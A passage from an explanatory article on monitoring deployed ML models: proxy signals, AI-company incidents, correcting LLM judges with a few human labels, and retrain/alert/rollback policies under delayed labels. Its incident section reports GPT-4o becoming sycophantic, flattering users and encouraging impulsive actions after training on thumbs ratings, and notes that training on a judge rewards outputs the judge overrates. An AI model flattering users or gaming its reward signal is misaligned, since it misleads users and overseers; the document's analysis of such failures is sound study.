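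Retries are also hard to interpret. A user may ask for a new answer because they found an error or because they want a second version of a good poem, and a user who doesn't retry may have believed a wrong answer. Ratings are also unclear evidence of correctness, because they measure whether users liked an answer, and users often can't tell whether it was correct.

### Three incidents at AI companies

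In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behavior.

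Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also weak evidence because its metrics, like the training rewards, included thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well on both.

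OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. OpenAI had announced changes to its training methods and system prompts in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

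In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers, and they were right. Three separate infrastructure bugs had degraded the answers. Anthropic had identified the bugs by September 12, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem had first looked like normal variation, and that 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model were affected in the worst hour.

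According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on its live systems.

Such a fault, like a drift confined to one region, is hard to detect from the overall error rate. If it doubles the error rate from 10% to 20% in 16% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 11.6%, and confirming that rise takes about 2,300 graded answers by the earlier sample-size formula. If the operator grades answers separately for each group of servers, about 70 from the affected group are enough.

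Something similar happened again in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting times | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
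| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like vague, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the bug. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

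Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised slower rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and said more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It said the fixes were possible because users sent specific, reproducible examples.

User feedback misled OpenAI but helped Anthropic, and automated evaluations missed the problem in all three incidents. An operator therefore can't decide in advance which proxy to rely on. When two proxies disagree, a small sample of careful human judgments is more useful than another week of data from either.

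### Correcting an AI judge with a few true labels

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It can grade far more answers than people can, but its errors don't average out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that estimates from a small set of human labels are noisy, while estimates from the judge alone are biased, partly because judges tend to avoid extreme grades.

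Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023, in a paper cited by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The judge grades all N cases, and people label a random sample of n. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ),

where f is the judge's grade and y the true label. The first term is the judge's average over all cases, and the second corrects it by the average difference between truth and judge in the sample.

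Suppose the judge passes 93% of 100,000 answers, and people check 500 of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 445 | 5 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 30 |

The judge scores 20 cases too high and five too low, so the average difference is −15/500, or −3 points. The corrected estimate is 90%.

The gain in precision depends on the variances. The true labels have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The differences are zero for 475 of the 500 answers, so their variance is only about 0.05. With that variance, 500 labels give a standard error of √(0.05/500), or one point. Without the judge, the same precision would take

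500 × 0.09 / 0.05 = 900

labels. The judge has therefore saved about 400 human labels. Having it grade a million more answers would save hardly any more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 differences.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge wrongly failed 50 right answers and wrongly passed 25 wrong ones, the variance of the differences would be about 0.15, and the estimate from the 500 labels would be only as precise as one from about 300 labels without the judge. PPI++, a refined version of the method, avoids this by giving the judge's grades less weight when they correlate weakly with the true labels. With the best weight, the same poor judge would make the 500 labels as precise as about 560 without it.

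### How reliable the judges are

Recent measurements suggest that substitute labels often save few human labels. *The RAT* (2026) evaluated a system that answers questions by looking up documents, using 200 human-labeled cases and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. Adding 5,000 cases labeled by the judge narrowed the confidence interval for the success rate only from 0.094 to 0.080. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 76 more human labels would have had the same effect. The judge's verdicts added little information because it had accepted too many wrong answers.

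A stronger model did not agree closely with people either. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the better of two chatbot answers, or declared a tie, and matched the human choice 68.34% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because people also differ over which answer they prefer, but whatever its cause, it makes the judge less useful for estimating how often people prefer a given model. In a simplified case with no ties, evenly split preferences and errors equally likely in both directions, 500 human labels combined with such a judge would be as informative as about 395 human labels alone under the plain formula, and about 580 with the best weight. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and uses the judge's choices mainly there.

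### When the correction goes out of date

The correction of −3 points applies only to one judge grading one mix of questions. Suppose the provider updates the judge, and the new version passes 97% of the same answers. With the old correction, the estimate rises from 90% to 94%, although the model being graded hasn't changed. The standard error is still about one point, so the mistake isn't visible in the result.

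The operator can repair this without new human labels because the 500 answers and their true labels are still valid. The operator only needs to have the new judge grade those answers again and then recompute the difference. Keeping the judge's version fixed between such checks prevents an update from making the difference outdated.

A change in the task takes more work to correct for, because the operator needs true labels for a random sample of recent answers. If users start asking more legal questions, the judge may pass 95% of answers when only 85% are right. The old correction gives 92%, seven points too high, and the old 500 answers contain too few legal questions to reveal the error. Spreading the 500 labels over a month, about 17 a day, keeps the correction reasonably current, though it will take weeks to fully reflect a sudden change. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*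 (2026), which studies a similar combination of AI verdicts and partial human checks, lists representative sampling and a stable judge among its assumptions.

Training the model on the judge's verdicts also makes the correction outdated, because training favors outputs that the judge overrates. The average verdict improves while the gap between verdict and truth grows, as probably happened with OpenAI's thumbs ratings. An operator who trains on a judge should therefore measure the result after every update with fresh human labels, or at least with a different judge that is unlikely to make the same errors.

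## Deciding whether to retrain, wait or roll back

An operator who suspects degradation can leave the model alone, raise an alert and gather labels, retrain the model, or restore an earlier version. These responses need different evidence, and when labels are late, some of that evidence may not exist yet.

### The labels each response needs

Leaving the model alone is reasonable if the operator has enough labels from a random sample to detect a serious fall in accuracy and has found none. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, for example, takes about 250 labels.

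An alert needs no labels, so it is the natural response to a label-free alarm.

Retraining needs labels from after the change, some to train the model and others to test it. For the first 120 days, the bank in the running example has no complete set of these labels.

Rolling back to an earlier model makes sense if the current one is worse than the one it replaced or was trained on faulty data. To compare the two models, the operator needs labels for cases that both have scored. The operator can usually detect a broken data feed without labels. Unless an old pattern has returned, rollback is a poor response to concept drift, because the earlier model learned from even older data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that an old model may also need its old feature definitions and data transformations, so the operator should save the whole configuration with each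 version.

### Retraining policies with immediate labels

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three retraining policies in 3,933 runs in which every label arrived right after the prediction. Periodic retraining followed a fixed schedule, error-threshold retraining started when the recent error rate exceeded a set level, and the third policy retrained when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. The main stream had 10,000 synthetic cases, with drift starting halfway through. Other streams used real data on network intrusions and consumer loans.

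In some runs, the model, a simple linear classifier, updated after every label. The retraining policy made no practical difference in these runs because the model had already adapted by the time a policy started a retrain. On the synthetic stream, accuracy after the drift was 77.1% to 77.2% with the three policies and 77.4% without retraining. None of 54 comparisons showed a meaningful difference, which Dasari defined as more than two percentage points and at least a medium effect size.

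In the other runs the model stayed frozen between retrains, and 44 of 54 comparisons showed a meaningful difference. The table gives accuracy after the drift on the synthetic stream.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

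Under abrupt drift, periodic retraining beat the error threshold by 8.6 points and ADWIN by 9.0 points. Under gradual drift, it beat the error threshold by 9.8 points and ADWIN by 16.0 points. Under recurring drift, the error threshold beat periodic retraining by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The error-threshold policy failed because it reacted to noise. It used 66% to 77% of its retrains before the drift began, and all of them when new models went into service quickly.

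The threshold may have been too low. Dasari set it at 27%, just above a normal error rate of 23.8%, but that rate probably came from models that updated after every label. Frozen models make more errors. Even with periodic retraining, they were wrong about 30% of the time after an abrupt drift, so a 27% threshold would keep triggering retrains.

Under gradual drift, ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its retrains, because the error rate rose too slowly for older and newer cases to differ clearly.

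Slow deployment also made the periodic schedule skip every second retrain. Each retrain took 520 steps in the slow setting, and none could start while another was in progress, so a schedule of one every 500 steps ran about ten retrains instead of 20. But slow deployment raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it stopped the policy from using all its retrains early. That is slightly above the 70.3% average for periodic retraining, so a triggered policy with a minimum gap between retrains might do as well as a schedule.

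The result for recurring drift may depend on timing too. The pattern switched every 1,000 steps, and with a budget of ten retrains, periodic retraining also ran every 1,000 steps. If the retrains coincided with the switches, each new model learned a pattern just as it ended. Periodic retraining might have done better with a slightly different interval.

Dasari did not test late labels. For a frozen model on a fixed schedule, slow deployment is a fair substitute, since in both cases the deployed model was trained on older data. When deployment time increased from 11 to 520 steps, periodic retraining lost less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift, and 4.9 points under recurring drift. But late labels would also delay the triggers, and a model that updates after every label would learn from outdated cases. The study doesn't show whether such a model would still make retraining unnecessary.

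### Three conditions for retraining

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed a decision procedure for late labels, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR). It retrains only if three conditions, which they call gates, hold at once:

1. A drift detector such as ADWIN has raised an alarm and estimated when the change began.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated change, so it contains no older cases.
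3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five points from its level before the change.

If the detector has raised an alarm but another condition fails, RAR sends an alert and keeps the current model. It also sends an alert if accuracy dips or the inputs look unusual without a drift alarm. If the missing labels arrive while the alarm is still active, it checks the conditions again and may retrain.

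RAR uses only cases up to the label frontier for anything that needs labels, such as measuring accuracy or comparing models. It checks inputs on the newest cases, so it can react to a broken data feed almost at once.

### Testing the new model on live cases

Every retrained model goes through a two-stage trial. It first handles 20% of new cases until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model scores the same cases in the background. Software engineers call this kind of gradual release a canary release. In a shadow deployment, by contrast, the new model scores live cases but nobody uses its answers.

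RAR restores the old model if the new model is clearly less accurate, if the new model does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs look faulty for a sustained period.

To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also pass a test at the end of the second stage. As in PORTAL, only cases that separate the two models count. If the new model alone is right on a cases and the old model alone on b cases, the test computes

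z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and requires z to be at least 1. Suppose exactly one model is right on 60 of the 600 cases. A split of 36 to 24 in favor of the new model gives z = 1.5, so RAR keeps it. A split of 33 to 27 gives 0.8, so RAR returns to the old model.

This test is lenient, since a new model that is no better than the old one would pass it about 16% of the time. Even so, detecting small improvements takes many labels. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy requires 376 labels for a three-point improvement and 3,391 for a one-point improvement.

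### How long one adaptation takes

Sadeghian and colleagues used a label delay of 800 cases and a training window of 2,700. The table shows how long RAR takes to respond to a change.

| Step | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first label from after the change | Label delay | 800 |
| Collect labels for 70% of the window | 0.7 × 2,700 | 1,890 |
| First trial stage | 300 / 0.2 + 800 | 2,300 |
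| Second trial stage | 600 + 800 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 6,390 |

Retraining starts after 2,690 cases, and the trial adds 3,700. If changes come less than about 6,390 cases apart, the next one arrives before RAR has finished responding to the last. The new model is useful earlier than that, since it handles all traffic from case 4,990. These figures assume that the detector raises its alarm within the first 2,690 cases, and a later alarm would delay every step that follows.

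The label delay occurs three times, once before retraining and once in each trial stage. For the bank, three delays of 120 days add up to almost a year, not counting the time it takes to collect the labels it needs.

The 70% rule would make the bank wait even longer. At any time, its newest 120,000 payments don't have final labels yet, and they can make up at most 30% of the window. The window must therefore hold at least 400,000 payments, so retraining would start 400 days after the change.

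The bank could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of labeled payments instead of a share of the window. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a way to find the smallest post-change sample that is enough to retrain a stable model. The bank could also hold back some labeled post-change payments from training and compare the two models on them. That comparison would avoid the two further delays, but it wouldn't reveal faults that appear only when the new model runs on live payments.

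### Results against simpler policies

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 streams in which labels arrived 800 cases late. Eight were unmodified real streams, and five were real streams with added drift or data faults. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every retrain, alert and rollback. They measured the penalty in prediction errors, so a retrain with a penalty of 100 has to prevent at least 100 errors to be worthwhile. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retrain, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

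When each retrain counted as only one error, either periodic retraining or retraining after every ADWIN alarm had the best or joint-best score on every stream. RAR beat ADWIN-triggered retraining on three streams and lost on nine, one of them by a trivial margin, with no clear difference on the remaining stream.

RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of costs in which it beat ADWIN-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no retraining:

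| Stream | Cost of a retrain, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, data fault followed by drift | 41–1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146–1,706 |
| Forest cover, added gradual drift | 162–1,984 |
| Electricity prices, added abrupt drift | 237–961 |

Below these ranges, at least one policy that retrains more freely does better. Above them, never retraining does.

To use such figures, an operator has to estimate how many errors would cost as much as one retrain. If a retrain costs $2,000 and an error costs $10, the answer is 200 errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also divides this number by the number of predictions in each period. At 1,000 predictions a day, the result is 0.2, so a retrain recovers its cost in one day if it raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, or in 20 days if it raises accuracy by one point.

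A simpler policy was a stronger competitor to RAR. It retrains after an ADWIN alarm only if the expected gain exceeds a penalty for retraining. It beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams when the penalty was one or ten errors. When the penalty was 100 errors, RAR was ahead on five streams.

The results roughly fit the calculation of adaptation time. On three streams, the changes were far enough apart for RAR to finish responding. It beat ADWIN-triggered retraining on two of these even when retraining was given little weight relative to errors, and on the third once a retrain counted as much as more than about 64 errors. On the other four streams, where changes came too quickly, RAR lost on three and showed no clear difference on the fourth. Seven streams are weak evidence, and RAR lost on one of the streams it had won when tested with a different learning algorithm.

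On the electricity stream with an added abrupt drift, RAR retrained twice on average before the drift, compared with 17 times for ADWIN-triggered retraining. Some of those 17 retrains may have been useful, because electricity prices also change on their own.

Removing the label delay raised RAR's average score by about 1,800 on one group of four streams but lowered it by about 21,000 on two streams of insect-sensor data. Better information alone can't explain a loss that large, but earlier labels also change when RAR retrains and which models pass the trial, and one unlucky choice can affect thousands of later predictions.

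### Removing the trial

When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the trial from RAR and counted each retrain as one error, its score rose on 11 of the 13 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on the other. Removing the trial also removed rollback, because RAR rolls back only during a trial.

A rough calculation shows how a trial can do more harm than good by delaying a better model. Suppose changes come 10,000 cases apart and the new model is five percentage points more accurate than the old one. If it takes over after 2,690 cases, it prevents about 365 errors before the next change. If a trial limits it to a fifth of the cases from case 2,690 to case 4,990, it prevents about 273, so the trial results in about 92 more errors.

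Now suppose the new model is five points worse. Without a trial, it causes 365 extra errors if nobody notices before the next change. If the first trial stage catches it, it causes 23, so the trial saves 342. With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile only if more than about one in five new models is bad, and that threshold would be higher if trials wrongly rejected some good models.

On the forest-cover stream, removing the trial increased the average number of retrains from 61 to 99 and raised the score by about 14,200. To cancel that gain, each of the 38 extra retrains would have to count as heavily as roughly 370 errors. The tests counted all errors equally. An operator would have a better reason to keep the trial if a bad model could do much more damage than a good one could prevent.

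The trial also did badly in the test meant to show its value, on airline data with a subtle fault that the input checks could not detect. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one model after the fault began. Its score was still about 25,800 lower than that of ADWIN-triggered retraining. The fault lasted until the end of the stream, so a model trained on the faulty data may have learned to work with it. A temporary fault would be a fairer test of rollback.

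RAR's rule for when to resume retraining looks more useful. After a rollback caused by faulty inputs, RAR normally waits until 200 cases in a row look clean. On a stream where real drift began soon after a fault ended, this rule reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a fixed wait of 5,000 cases. Sadeghian and colleagues built that stream to show the difference, after an earlier test found none.

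### Choosing an action from a risk bound

Drift2Act, the controller designed by Lamaakal and colleagues, bases its decisions on how high the error rate could plausibly be:

1. It requests labels for a random sample from the latest 1,024 cases whose labels can be known.
2. It adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate. The result is an upper bound that, like the sequential tests described earlier, remains valid under repeated checks.
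3. If the bound is at most 20%, the controller chooses a cheap action. It can do nothing, recalibrate the scores, use test-time adaptation or request more labels.
4. If the bound is above 20%, it hands some cases to people and schedules a rollback. If it has rolled back too recently, it schedules a retrain instead.

To choose between actions that need few resources, the controller estimates the probability of each kind of drift from the inputs, the model's confidence and its calibration. It uses these probabilities to weight the benefits listed for each action in a table based on simulations. For example, if the estimated probability is 80% for concept drift and 20% for covariate shift, requesting labels has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, compared with 0.38 for test-time adaptation. The controller then subtracts a penalty for the resources each action uses before choosing.

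Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on tissue images from several hospitals, with labels that arrived 50 steps late. A retrain cost 12 units, a rollback 1.5 and a label 0.05.

| Method | Total cost | Steps with error rate above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
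| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Recovery took 54 steps with no label delay and 78 with a delay of 100. Cutting the label budget from 5,000 to 1,000 labels had a similar effect, increasing recovery time from 55 to 86 steps.

The published settings are hard to reconcile with these results. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels per step, and even with 64 the formula gives a margin of about 30 points. The bound would therefore exceed 20% even if the sample contained no errors, and the controller should hand cases to people at every step. But Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions in only about 10% of steps. They may have pooled labels from several steps or used a tighter formula than the one they describe.

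The zero in the table may also be partly due to human help. When the controller hands cases to people, the error rate covers only the cases the model still handles, and the results don't include how many were handed over.

The bound also applies only up to the label frontier, so it would cover only payments at least 120 days old unless the bank paid investigators to check a random sample of recent ones.

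*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its past choices, to decide when to retrain a model whose labels arrive late. Such an algorithm would have little to learn from if the operator retrained only a few times a year.

### A decision table

The operator should rule out two problems before deciding whether to retrain. If a data feed is broken, the operator should fix it and, if the current model was trained on the faulty data, restore an earlier one. If a newly released model performs worse than its predecessor on the same labeled cases, the operator should restore the predecessor.

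Otherwise, retraining is worthwhile if

accuracy gain × (cases between changes − cases until the new model is in service) > cost of a retrain in errors.

If retraining raises accuracy by five percentage points, changes occur every 10,000 cases, and the new model enters service 4,990 cases after a change, it will prevent about 250 errors before the next one. Retraining is then worthwhile only if preventing those errors is worth more than the resources retraining uses. A longer label delay reduces the number of errors prevented.

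In the table, changes are "rare" if the time between them is usually longer than the time needed to collect labels, retrain and deploy the new model, and "frequent" otherwise. The recommendations are rough because the best policy varied so much between streams.

| Label delay | Label rate | Changes | Cost of retraining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | Rare | Low | Update after each label, or retrain on a schedule |
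| Short | High | Rare | High | Retrain after a confirmed fall in accuracy if the expected gain exceeds the cost, and test the new model first |
| Short | High | Frequent | Low | Update after each label if possible; otherwise retrain often and keep old models in case their patterns return |
| Short | High | Frequent | High | Keep the model and send doubtful cases to people |
| Short | Low | Rare | Low or high | Alert, label random recent cases, and retrain once enough labels postdate the change and the gain exceeds the cost |
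| Short | Low | Frequent | Low or high | Keep the model, use the labels to monitor it, and limit what it may decide alone |
| Long | High | Rare | Low or high | Alert now, retrain when labels from after the change arrive if the gain exceeds the cost, and test on labeled cases kept out of training |
| Long | Low | Rare | Low or high | Alert, pay for quick labels on random recent cases if possible, and otherwise wait |
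| Long | High or low | Frequent | Low or high | Don't retrain on late labels alone; pay for quick labels or send more cases to people |
| Labels never arrive | None | Rare or frequent | Low or high | Alert, check the inputs, and adapt only if there is good reason to assume a particular kind of shift |
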